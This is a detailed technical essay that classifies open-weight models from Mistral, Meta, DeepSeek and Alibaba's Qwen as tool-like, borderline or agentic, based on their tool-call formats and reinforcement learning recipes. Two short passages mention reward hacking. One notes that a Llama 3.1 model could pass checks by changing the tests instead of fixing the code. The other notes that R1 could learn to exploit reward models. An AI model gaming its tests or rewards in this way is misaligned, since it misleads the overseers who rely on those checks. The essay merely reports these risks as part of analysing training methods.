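A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, and its vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can use. The original Mistral 7B had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Developers can add extra tokens and reserve some of them as markers for tool calls. Ordinary typing never produces these markers, so when one appears in the output, the scaffold can treat it as the start of a tool call. A model that marks tool calls with ordinary words might trigger a tool by accident, for instance while explaining to a user how tool calls work.

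Mistral doesn't explain in its model card what the 768 new entries are for. The company probably rounded the vocabulary up to 32,768, a power of two, and left most of the new entries spare. Hosts also give 32,768 as the context length of version 0.3, a coincidence that is easy to misread.

Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3*, which covers the base checkpoint, lists the larger vocabulary as the only change, and only the instruct model's card mentions function calling. Mistral therefore seems to have made room for the function-calling markers in the base model's vocabulary and taught the model to use them in post-training.

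That is an inference from two short lists. Mistral didn't publish the training data, the method or any tool-use scores on these cards. "Supports function calling" is weak evidence of training on the format, but it is the developer's own claim about the model, so it is stronger evidence than a tool slot in a template. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 counts here as borderline, and the class is provisional under both rules. A stricter reader could reasonably call it tool-like.

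The date is also indirect, because it comes from OpenRouter's listing *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3* (2024), dated 27 May 2024. Mistral may have published the weights a little earlier. OpenRouter, which sells access to models on many companies' servers, also warns that function calling depends on the provider. The weights are the same everywhere, but some providers' software doesn't turn the model's output into calls that a program can run, so a customer who tried version 0.3 through one of them would conclude that it couldn't use tools.

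### The Mixtral models and what followed

Mistral's larger models of the period are "mixtures of experts". *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, in which each layer contains eight separate groups of parameters and a small router network picks two of them for each token. The model runs faster because it uses only some of its many parameters at a time. Mistral released the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and reports that the model outperformed Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks. The design affects speed and cost but not whether the model can act, and Mixtral 8x7B is provisionally classed as tool-like.

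Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, is harder to classify. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it scored 48.5% on Nexus, a function-calling benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 37.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much newer closed model, 45.7%. Mixtral 8x22B could clearly write function calls, but the calculator tests on Llama 2 show that a model can do this without training, so Meta's result doesn't establish whether Mistral trained it on a call format. If Mistral did, the model is borderline and predates Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Otherwise it is tool-like.

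Mistral released many more open-weight models between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* reports structured tool calls for one line, Mistral-Small, which suggests that the models from this period are at least borderline. Without Mistral's own account of each release, they remain unsorted.

### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruct version. The prompt format in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has roles for the system (standing instructions), the user and the assistant, with no role for a tool. A scaffold could paste a tool's result into a user message, but the model had no standard way to distinguish that result from something a person had typed.

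*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists Meta's releases and marks whether each one supports tool use. All four April 2024 releases are marked "no", so they are tool-like.

Llama 3.1 followed in July, with a new 405-billion-parameter size. Meta trained the instruct models to search the web with Brave Search, run code and analyse files with a Python interpreter, and do mathematics with Wolfram Alpha. It also trained them to call unfamiliar functions from a description alone.

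Meta extended the prompt format to support tool calling. A developer switches on the built-in tools with a few lines in the system message. To run code, the model outputs a marker for Python, then the code, then a marker that ends the message. This last marker differs from the one that ends the model's turn, so the scaffold can detect that it needs to return a result. In its notes on tool calling, Meta recommends the 70- and 405-billion-parameter instruct models for applications, which suggests that it had less confidence in the smallest model.

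The training data came in stages.

1. Earlier Llama 3 checkpoints wrote questions that needed a tool, such as questions about events after the training data ended. The model then wrote the call, Meta's software ran it, and the model wrote an answer from the result. Meta filtered out around 30% of this data because the calls failed to run or had the wrong format.
2. Meta repeated the process with questions that needed at least two calls, and had the model write down its reasoning between them.
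3. Human annotators then took over. At each step they read two possible next messages and picked one, or edited one if both had serious problems. The chosen message joined the conversation and the annotators moved on to the next step. They could not change what the tools returned.
4. The tasks became harder as the model improved. Annotators began with single calls and moved on to conversations, then to tasks with more than three steps and cases in which a tool returned nothing useful.

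To teach the model to use functions it hadn't seen, Meta extracted real function calls from a large collection of public code and had Llama 3 write a matching user question for each. Meta also included easy questions for the model to answer directly while tools were switched on, so that it would learn when not to call one.

Tool use was a modest part of the data. Meta counts it together with reasoning, and the combined category made up 21.19% of the supervised fine-tuning data and 5.89% of the human preference data. Preference examples in this category averaged 1.6 turns, compared with 3.8 for all the preference data.

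Meta tested the results on two function-calling benchmarks, BFCL and Nexus. A dash means that Meta gives no score.

| Model | BFCL (%) | Nexus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 38.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | – | 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 80.5 | 56.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 90.2 | 45.7 |

On function-calling benchmarks, the largest Llama 3.1 model performed about as well as the best closed models of the time. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right arguments, so they are good evidence for the interface rule but weak evidence about whether a model can finish a thirty-step task.

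### Why Llama 3.1 fails the training rule

Meta's post-training recipe combines supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation. Meta says it chose this fairly simple recipe over more complex reinforcement learning algorithms, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. In rejection sampling, the model writes 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and that response becomes training data. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model to make the better response in each pair more likely. Meta repeated the cycle six times.

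In some of the tool data, the training signal comes from comparing single messages, even though the data looks like agentic training because the trajectories have several steps and the tools really run. When an annotator picks between two messages on the fourth step of a task, the first three steps are fixed context, like a prompt. The model learns which message is better at that point, but gets no signal from whether the task succeeded. In the notation of the two formulas for chat and agent training, the horizon T is still one, but the starting state contains a lot of history.

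An annotator may prefer a message because it looks likely to help in later steps, so the preference can reflect some information about those steps, but only through the annotator's guess.

Meta's coding data is harder to classify. To make about a million synthetic conversations, Meta had the model solve programming problems and write tests for its solutions. Software then checked the code and ran the tests. If anything failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. Meta kept only the conversations that ended with every check passed, and about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. The model therefore acts over several turns, an environment responds, and Meta selects the training data by outcome.

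This is mathematically close to reinforcement learning. The standard formula for improving a model from rewards is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇ log π(τ) ],

where τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its reward, π(τ) is the probability that the model produces the outputs in it, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters θ. Suppose R is 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The failed trajectories then vanish from the average, and each successful one contributes ∇ log π(τ), which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning on that trajectory would contribute. Filtering by outcome and then fine-tuning amounts to one large, slow step of reinforcement learning.

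Reinforcement learning, however, usually collects new trajectories from the current model after each small update, while Meta built its dataset in bulk. Most reinforcement learning methods also compare each reward with an average, so that failures make the model less likely to repeat what it did. Meta instead discarded the failed trajectories. The check was also fairly weak, because after a failed test the model could change the test instead of the code.

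Meta's own vocabulary doesn't settle the question, because it changed. In 2023 Touvron and colleagues called rejection sampling one of the "two RL algorithms" they used for Llama 2-Chat. A year later Meta listed the same method among its simple alternatives to more complex reinforcement learning. A rule based on developers' documentation will reflect some of these changes in wording.

Llama 3.1 Instruct still fails the training rule, for a reason that doesn't depend on the label. Meta used the outcome filter to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a rule that accepted this would also have to accept every model fine-tuned on filtered trajectories. For the tool data, Meta dropped rejection sampling because it didn't improve results on its tool benchmarks. The instruct models pass the interface rule with better documentation than almost any other release of their time, so they belong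 firmly in the borderline class.

Later Llama releases kept the format. Meta's *Llama 3.3* documentation describes the model's prompt format as fully compatible with Llama 3.1, with the same built-in tools. Llama 3.3 was released in December 2024. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta documents four roles, including one for tool output. These usage guides don't cover agentic reinforcement learning, so both releases are provisionally borderline. That classification is compatible with the "general" label that *Same Payload, Different Channel* gave Llama 3.3.

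### One name, several classes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Llama 3 models in its summary as able to "natively support" tool usage, but Meta later explains that all the results are for Llama 3.1, which it calls Llama 3 for brevity. Someone who reads only the summary and downloads Llama 3 8B Instruct gets the April model, which has no tool-call format. Of the ten releases Meta lists, only the three sizes of Llama 3.1 Instruct have tool use.

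The name "Mistral 7B" causes the same problem. Meta's comparison table gives "Mistral 7B" a BFCL score of 60.4%, but the name doesn't identify which version Meta tested. By July 2024 there were three instruct versions, and only the last, version 0.3, had function calling. The score measures a trained skill if Meta tested version 0.3 and general ability without that training if it tested an earlier one, so it can't be used as evidence of either until the version is known.

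Context length doesn't help to identify the versions with tool calling. Mistral 7B Instruct's context length grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens one version before the model gained function calling. The Llama 3.1 base models handle 128,000 tokens, the same as the instruct models, but don't support tool use.

The sorting therefore has to use dated releases with full version numbers. All base checkpoints in both families are tool-like, and the table covers the versions that came after them.

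| Release | Date | Tool-call format | Agentic reinforcement learning | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | None | None | Tool-like |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, first version | 2023 | None | None | Tool-like |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Before v0.3 | None documented | Not disclosed | Tool-like, provisional |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Paper of January 2024 | None documented | Not disclosed | Tool-like, provisional |
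| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | Unconfirmed | Not disclosed | Tool-like or borderline |
| Llama 3 Instruct | April 2024 | None | None | Tool-like |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | By 27 May 2024 | Yes, training implied | Not disclosed | Borderline, provisional |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | July 2024 | Yes, training documented | None | Borderline |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | December 2024 | Yes, same as 3.1 | Not disclosed | Borderline, provisional |
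| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Yes | Not disclosed | Borderline, provisional |

The table leaves out Llama 3.2, a set of smaller and image-reading models from September 2024, and the later Mistral models because they need to be checked separately. Meta's Muse models and Mistral Large 4 date from 2026.

The provisional entries are provisional mostly because the developers published so little. Meta's 2024 report is detailed enough to show that Llama 3.1 fell just short of the training rule. Mistral's model card for version 0.3 has only three short points, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Mistral trained the model with reward in a simulated environment.

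## Is DeepSeek R1 an agent, and what of the V3 model it was built on?

DeepSeek R1 isn't an agent by either rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with heavy reinforcement learning, but the model answered each problem in a single turn and had no tools. V3, released in December 2024, a month before R1, is provisionally tool-like. Both models were trained from the base checkpoint DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1 wasn't built on the V3 that people chat with. Later models in the V3 line are agentic, starting with V3.2-Exp in September 2025 or possibly with the version just before it.

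R1 was trained with a lot of reinforcement learning but has no tool-call format, so it is a good test of whether the training rule identifies the right kind of reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 Instruct, by contrast, has a trained tool-call format but no agentic reinforcement learning.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

V3-Base is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of which are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes two stages of post-training.

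The first was supervised fine-tuning on 1.5 million examples. For mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles, DeepSeek wanted the accuracy of R1's answers without their length. It trained specialist models, partly on answers from an internal version of R1, and used the specialists' best answers to train V3. For creative writing, role play and simple questions, an older DeepSeek model wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

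The second stage was reinforcement learning. A program set the reward when it could check the result, as with a numerical answer or code that has to pass tests. Otherwise, a reward model set it.

This account mentions neither tool calls nor an environment that responds to the model, so V3 fails the training rule. It also doesn't mention training on a tool-call format or specify whether V3's chat template has a slot for tools. V3 therefore belongs provisionally in the tool-like class.

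DeepSeek reports that V3 solved 42.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24.5% for Llama 3.1 405B and 50.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used Agentless, a scaffold that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps and doesn't let it choose what to do next. The score is evidence that V3 could write good patches when a program showed it where to look, which is a tool-like skill.

### Sixteen attempts at every question

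DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow one question through it.

1. A program puts the question into a short template, which tells the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer.
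2. The model writes 16 separate responses, each up to 32,768 tokens long.
3. Another program scores every response. A right answer earns an accuracy reward, and correct use of the markers earns a format reward of equal weight.
4. The training software compares each score with the other 15. It then adjusts the parameters so that better-than-average responses become more likely and worse ones less likely.

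The comparison in the last step is the core of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. Response number *i* gets an "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r stands for the 16 scores and std is their standard deviation. Suppose all 16 responses use the markers properly and four have the right answer. The format reward is the same for everyone and cancels out. Each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the question teaches the model nothing.

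DeepSeek did this for 32 questions at a time over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses, and doubled the limit on response length after step 8,200. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked or revised its own work.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a thought. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added several stages:

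- supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning;
- reinforcement learning of the same kind, with an extra reward for staying in one language;
- supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems;
- a last round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, which brought in reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 steps.

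DeepSeek kept that final part short because the model could learn to exploit the reward models if it trained against them for longer.

### Why a grader is not an environment

In the notation for chat and agent training, all of R1's reinforcement learning has a horizon T of one, because each whole response counts as a single action. The grading program runs after the response ends, and its output goes to the training software, never to the model.

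The closest R1 came to agentic training was a set of about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub. Each had a description of the fault, the faulty code and a set of failing tests. The model had to find and fix the defect, and its reward depended on the tests. A developer would use the same materials to train a coding agent, but R1 couldn't run anything. In the price-conversion example, a model trained this way would have received no reward for its first fix, because it broke the test for European prices, and would not have learned how to respond to that failure.

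In R1's training, everything the model reads after the prompt is its own writing. In agentic training, part of the text comes from outside, and the model has to deal with results it couldn't have predicted. This difference remains however one measures the horizon, even if every token counts as an action and R1's training therefore looks like a sequence of tens of thousands of decisions.

DeepSeek lists among R1's limitations that the model cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators. It also reports that examples in the larger fine-tuning set average 1.0 rounds of conversation, and that it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long. R1 has no tool-call format and no agentic reinforcement learning, so it clearly belongs in the tool-like class. R1-Zero is tool-like for the same reasons.

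DeepSeek's scores fit this history.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (percentile among humans) | 51.6 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |

R1 doubled V3's mathematics score and scored seven points higher on software repair, a gain of a little over two standard errors on 500 problems. R1-Zero gained almost nothing on software repair. DeepSeek capped V3's responses at 8,192 tokens, so the comparison isn't perfectly even, but the cap would have lowered V3's mathematics score at least as much as its repair score.

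### The case for calling R1 an agent

The other answer is based on how R1 behaves. R1 breaks a problem into parts, tries one approach, identifies a mistake and tries another, sometimes over thousands of tokens. On this view, that is planning, which is much of what people mean by agency, and a scaffold would only have to give R1 a way to act.

Some of R1's apparent agency is styling. DeepSeek had annotators rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational voice because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. As a result, R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we". DeepSeek warns that this style mostly reflects its own design choices and isn't a sign of autonomous problem-solving. The gain in mathematics scores is real, though, and R1-Zero made most of it before anyone edited the style of its reasoning.

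A second argument looks at what came afterwards. DeepSeek wrote in the R1 paper that building a reinforcement learning environment for tool use would not be hard, and expected the next version to have it. Its later agentic models use the same algorithm and the same kind of outcome reward. If R1 was one easy step from being an agent, the tool-like label seems to miss something important. (DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate R1, and those are separate releases.)

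People who care more about goals than actions have a third reason, since by Bengio's standard nearly every chat model has some agency, including V3 and R1. The two rules aren't designed to detect that kind of agency, so the label "tool-like" doesn't guarantee that a model has no goals.

The first two arguments share an assumption that can be tested, namely that long reasoning gives a model a head start as an agent.

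### Does long reasoning give a head start?

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family to solve problems by writing code and running it in a code interpreter. They did not train R1, but one of their starting models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, reasons at length before it answers, as R1 does. They compared it with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size.

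The researchers first gave the instruction model supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trajectories, which they made by having a larger Qwen coding model solve problems with the interpreter. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using a modified GRPO, on 30,000 mathematics, science and programming problems. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, each tool call added 0.1 up to a limit, and very long responses lost points.

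| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As released, without tools | 63.3 | 47.4 |
| As released, with tools | 17.9 | 16.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, with tools | 33.2 | 29.8 |
| After reinforcement learning too, with tools | 70.9 | 68.1 |

Before it was taught to use an interpreter, the released model scored 45 points lower with one than without on the 2024 problems, and 31 points lower on the 2025 ones. Reinforcement learning with a slightly different setting brought the final model to 70.0% on AIME 2025. Yu and colleagues report 53.5% on the same problems for R1-Zero without tools, although R1-Zero has more than 150 times as many parameters.

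The thinking model went through the same reinforcement learning without the 3,000 trajectories. It started with strong scores but rarely called the interpreter, and its average number of calls fell to zero during training, even though the reward included a bonus for every call. This is probably because GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in the sampled responses. If none of the responses to a question contains a tool call, the bonus can't favor one response over another, and a model that can already solve many problems without tools is unlikely to produce a call by chance.

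Yu and colleagues then tried giving the thinking model the same supervised fine-tuning first. It began to use the interpreter and did much better than before, but it only roughly matched the instruction model. They conclude that instruction models are a better starting point, since a reasoning model has to learn tool use and unlearn overthinking at the same time.

That conclusion is a bit stronger than the results support. When both models had the fine-tuning, they finished about equal, and this comparison appears only as plotted curves. The striking failure came from a thinking model without the fine-tuning, but there is no matching run of the instruction model without it, and that model might have struggled too. The experiment does support the weaker claim that long reasoning wasn't a head start.

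The study also covers only models of 4 and 7 billion parameters and one main tool, and Yu and colleagues warn that larger models may respond differently to reinforcement learning. The avoidance also depends on the task. Yu and colleagues note that reasoning models do call search engines when a question needs facts the models don't have. Long reasoning isn't harmful in itself. The best agents thought more before each call and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded, while the weaker ones called the tool often and badly.

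This weakens the idea that R1 was an agent lacking only a scaffold. If a model like R1 is given a hard mathematics problem and an interpreter, it will probably ignore the interpreter. DeepSeek may be right that the environment would be easy to build, but the model also has to call tools now and then before reward can teach it to call them well.

### How the V3 line became agentic

DeepSeek also ran into this problem. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), published in December 2025, explains that the company had reasoning data without tools and tool data without reasoning. DeepSeek gave the model written instructions to call tools while reasoning. This didn't work reliably, but it occasionally produced the right kind of trajectory, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. This is what one would expect from the experiments with the small Qwen models, although DeepSeek's model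 is more than 100 times their size.

DeepSeek also had to change how long the model's reasoning stays in its context. R1 drops its earlier reasoning whenever a new message arrives. This is harmless in a chat but wasteful in a 20-turn task, because the model has to work through the whole problem again after every tool result. V3.2 keeps its reasoning until the user sends a new message.

Even with this change, the model loses its reasoning in some scaffolds, including Roo Code and Terminus, because they return tool results as user messages. DeepSeek advises turning off thinking mode in such scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, V3.2 scored 46.4% with thinking in the Claude Code scaffold and 39.3% without thinking in Terminus.

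The agentic reinforcement learning used about 85,000 tasks of four kinds.

| Task | Number | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real code that the model can run |
| Problems for a code interpreter | 5,908 | Real notebook software |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Synthetic |

The software tasks succeeded R1's bug-fixing problems. DeepSeek collected millions of pairs of bug reports and human fixes from GitHub and had an agent build a working copy of each project. It kept a project only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. The model could now run the tests before submitting its work.

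For the general tasks, an agent wrote the environments as well. It collected data from the internet into a database, wrote functions for querying the data, and invented a task together with a program to check the answer. It then made the task harder in rounds. One example is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels or restaurants and a food budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. The model has 15 functions for looking up cities, prices and transport. DeepSeek discarded any task that the model failed in all 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, V3.2-Exp solved 12% and the best closed model solved 62%.

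These synthetic environments supplied only about 5% of the tasks, although DeepSeek presents them as a main advance. Most of the agentic training took place in real software.

V3.2 trained on these tasks alongside mathematics and general questions, and its post-training budget was more than 10% of its pre-training budget. It solved 73.1% of SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's scaffold and between 72% and 74% in others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2%. V3 scored 42.0% a year earlier in a different setup, so the improvement reflects both better training and a better scaffold. V3.2 passes both rules, so it is agentic.

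### Dating the change

The 2025 report on V3.2 also helps to date the change. DeepSeek states that V3.2-Exp, the experimental version it evaluated in September 2025, had the same post-training pipeline, with agent training merged into the reinforcement learning stage, so V3.2-Exp is agentic too. Its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, had an "identical post-training strategy" to V3.2-Exp, but DeepSeek mentions this only in passing, while comparing how much people liked the two models in chat. That evidence supports classing V3.1-Terminus as agentic only provisionally.

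There is less evidence about DeepSeek's models from earlier in 2025. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) dates V3-0324, an update to V3, to March. It also describes the model's fine-tuning as reinforcement learning on 1.5 million human-rated prompts, which looks like a garbled version of V3's 1.5 million supervised examples. This apparent error shows why the training rule accepts only the developer's own account. *DeepSeek-V3.2* confirms that V3-0324 had reinforcement learning but not what kind. Moonshot measured a gain of only 2.2 points when V3-0324 used tools, which gives no reason to suspect agentic training. R1-0528, a May update to R1, and the first version of V3.1 need checking against DeepSeek's own notes before they can be sorted.

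The V3.2 family also has a tool-like member, V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning data only, with a weaker penalty for long answers. It reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and beat V3.2 in mathematics and programming contests. DeepSeek reports no tool-use scores for it, and the training DeepSeek describes would fail the training rule. The classification is provisional because it depends on that description alone.

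| Release | Date | Tool-call format | Agentic reinforcement learning | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Unconfirmed | None described | Tool-like, provisional |
| R1-Zero and R1 | January 2025 | None | None | Tool-like |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Unconfirmed | Not disclosed | Tool-like or borderline |
| V3.1-Terminus | By September 2025 | Implied | Implied by a later report | Agentic, provisional |
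| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Agentic |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Agentic |
| V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | None documented | None described | Tool-like, provisional |

DeepSeek moved from single answers to agentic training in at most nine months, between R1 and V3.2-Exp, and documented the change about two months after V3.2-Exp appeared. DeepSeek V4, from 2026, belongs with the other models of that year.

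## Where do the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families fall?

Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, is provisionally borderline. In the Qwen3 family, released in April 2025, the two flagship models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, are agentic. The six smaller ones are borderline because Alibaba trained them to imitate the flagships and didn't put them through the same reinforcement learning. Qwen3-Coder, released in July 2025, is agentic.

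Qwen is the hardest family to sort because one name covers so many releases. Qwen2.5 alone came in seven sizes, each with a base and an instruct version, along with separate models for mathematics and code. Sorting Qwen wrongly also affects many people. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) cites an analysis in which Qwen is the most downloaded model family in the world.

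### Qwen2.5 and its two tool tokens

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that Alibaba's Qwen team increased the number of control tokens, the special markers that organise a conversation, from 3 to 22. Two of the new tokens are for tools. The team also lists "easier tool use" among the improvements over Qwen2. The chat template supports the tool-call format of Hermes, a family of fine-tuned open models. In this format, the system message describes the available functions and the model writes each call as JSON between two markers.

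The Qwen team doesn't explain how Qwen2.5 learned to use these markers. It describes more than a million supervised fine-tuning examples under headings such as mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and understanding tables, but none for tool use. The account of the coding data mentions agents, but those agents wrote and checked programming examples in nearly 40 languages, and Qwen2.5 learned from the finished examples.

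Reinforcement learning had two stages. In the first, the team sampled answers to questions with checkable solutions, then trained the model with direct preference optimisation on about 150,000 pairs, each with one passing and one failing answer. In the second, the model wrote eight responses to each question, a reward model scored them for qualities such as truthfulness and conciseness, and GRPO (the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1) made the better ones more likely. Both stages treat a whole response as one action, and neither includes an environment that responds to the model.

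Qwen2.5 therefore fails the training rule, based on a fairly full account of its reinforcement learning. The evidence that it passes the interface rule is weaker. As with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the developer added markers for tools and claimed that tool use had improved. If Qwen never trained the model on those markers, Qwen2.5 would be tool-like. Since Qwen2.5 fails the training rule, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* overstates the case when it describes the whole Qwen family as having dedicated agentic training.

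QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, remains unsorted because only people outside its development team have called its training agentic. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes it as trained directly for reasoning with reinforcement learning.

### A switch for thinking

Users can choose whether a Qwen3 model reasons at length before it answers or replies directly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the two flagship models.

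1. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions to hard problems. QwQ-32B wrote the candidate solutions, and the team filtered them.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,995 problems, each with a way to check the answer. Over 170 steps, the 235-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, which the team calls "thinking mode fusion".
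4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

The third stage creates the switch. A user can add a short written flag to a message, and if a conversation contains several flags, the model follows the latest one. A developer can also turn thinking off in the chat template. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the template then starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. Developers can also cap the reasoning. When the model reaches the cap, software inserts a sentence telling it to answer now, and the model answers from its reasoning so far. The Qwen team reports that it never trained the model to do this.

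Both modes use the same weights, so they get the same class. The mode does affect test scores, sometimes by a lot. The largest model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 40.1% with it off. On version 3 of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, it scored 70.8% with thinking on and 68.0% with it off.

The template also supports work over many steps. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the template decides which earlier reasoning to keep by searching backwards for the latest message from the user, skipping tool results. DeepSeek described a similar change for V3.2 months later.

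### The sentence that decides the flagships' class

The fourth stage covers instruction following, formatting, human preferences, "agent ability" and some specialised tasks. For agent ability, the Qwen team reports training the model to call tools through designated interfaces, using "complete multi-turn interaction cycles with real environment execution feedback". The stated aim was to improve long-horizon decision-making.

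The passage is enough to satisfy the training rule, which requires reward-based training over several turns in an environment that responds. It also satisfies the interface rule, because it describes training on the interfaces and not just a template that supports them. Qwen's *Key Concepts* documentation confirms that the released template has a tool-call format similar to that of Hermes. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B are therefore agentic.

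The team doesn't disclose how many agent tasks there were, though, or which tools they used or how many turns they took. It used three kinds of reward in this stage: fixed rules, a language model comparing the response with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. It doesn't specify which applied to the agent tasks. A fixed rule could check whether the task was finished, or only whether each call was correctly written. That difference would matter to Bengio and others who worry about rewarding models for outcomes, but the training rule as written doesn't depend on it.

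The team tested Qwen3-32B after each stage. The scores below are from tests with thinking on. ToolUse is the team's own benchmark, which checks whether the model recognises what the user wants and writes tool calls with the right format and arguments.

| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolUse (%) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| BFCL v3 (%) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
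| AIME 2024 (%) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |

The fourth stage raised the ToolUse score by 15 points and the BFCL score by about two. ToolUse probably resembles the training tasks more closely than BFCL does, and some of its gain may come from the formatting practice in the same stage. The model had already scored 69% on BFCL before any documented agent training. With thinking off, the finished Qwen3-32B scored 63.0% on BFCL, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no agentic reinforcement learning, scored 62.8%. The Qwen team took some of its comparison scores from the public leaderboard, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a large jump in function calling.

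The team closes by saying it plans to spend more computing power on reinforcement learning, especially for agents that learn from their environment. This suggests agent training was a modest part of the work on the April models.

### What the smaller models copied

Qwen3's other models have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. The largest of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. The team trained all six by distillation instead of the four stages. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher".

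The student first trained on the teacher's finished responses, both with and without thinking. It then wrote responses of its own, and the team adjusted its parameters to bring the probabilities it gave each token closer to the teacher's. The measure to reduce was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be written as

KL(p‖q) = E[ log p(x) − log q(x) ],

where x is a response, p(x) is the probability that the student writes it, q(x) is the probability that the teacher would, and E averages over the student's own responses. The report doesn't specify the direction of the divergence, but this one fits a method in which the student does the writing.

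Distillation in this form is closely related to reinforcement learning. Reducing the divergence means increasing the average of log q(x), with a bonus for varied responses, so log q(x) acts as a reward. If the student opens a tool call where the teacher would have done so with probability 0.9, the reward for that choice is −0.11. If the teacher's probability is 0.01, the reward is −4.61.

But the reward comes from the teacher's rating of the text. Qwen doesn't mention any environment in which the students acted, and its published comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning covers only mathematics and code. The six smaller models therefore fail the training rule. They pass the interface rule because they share the template and learned from teachers trained on it, so they belong in the borderline class.

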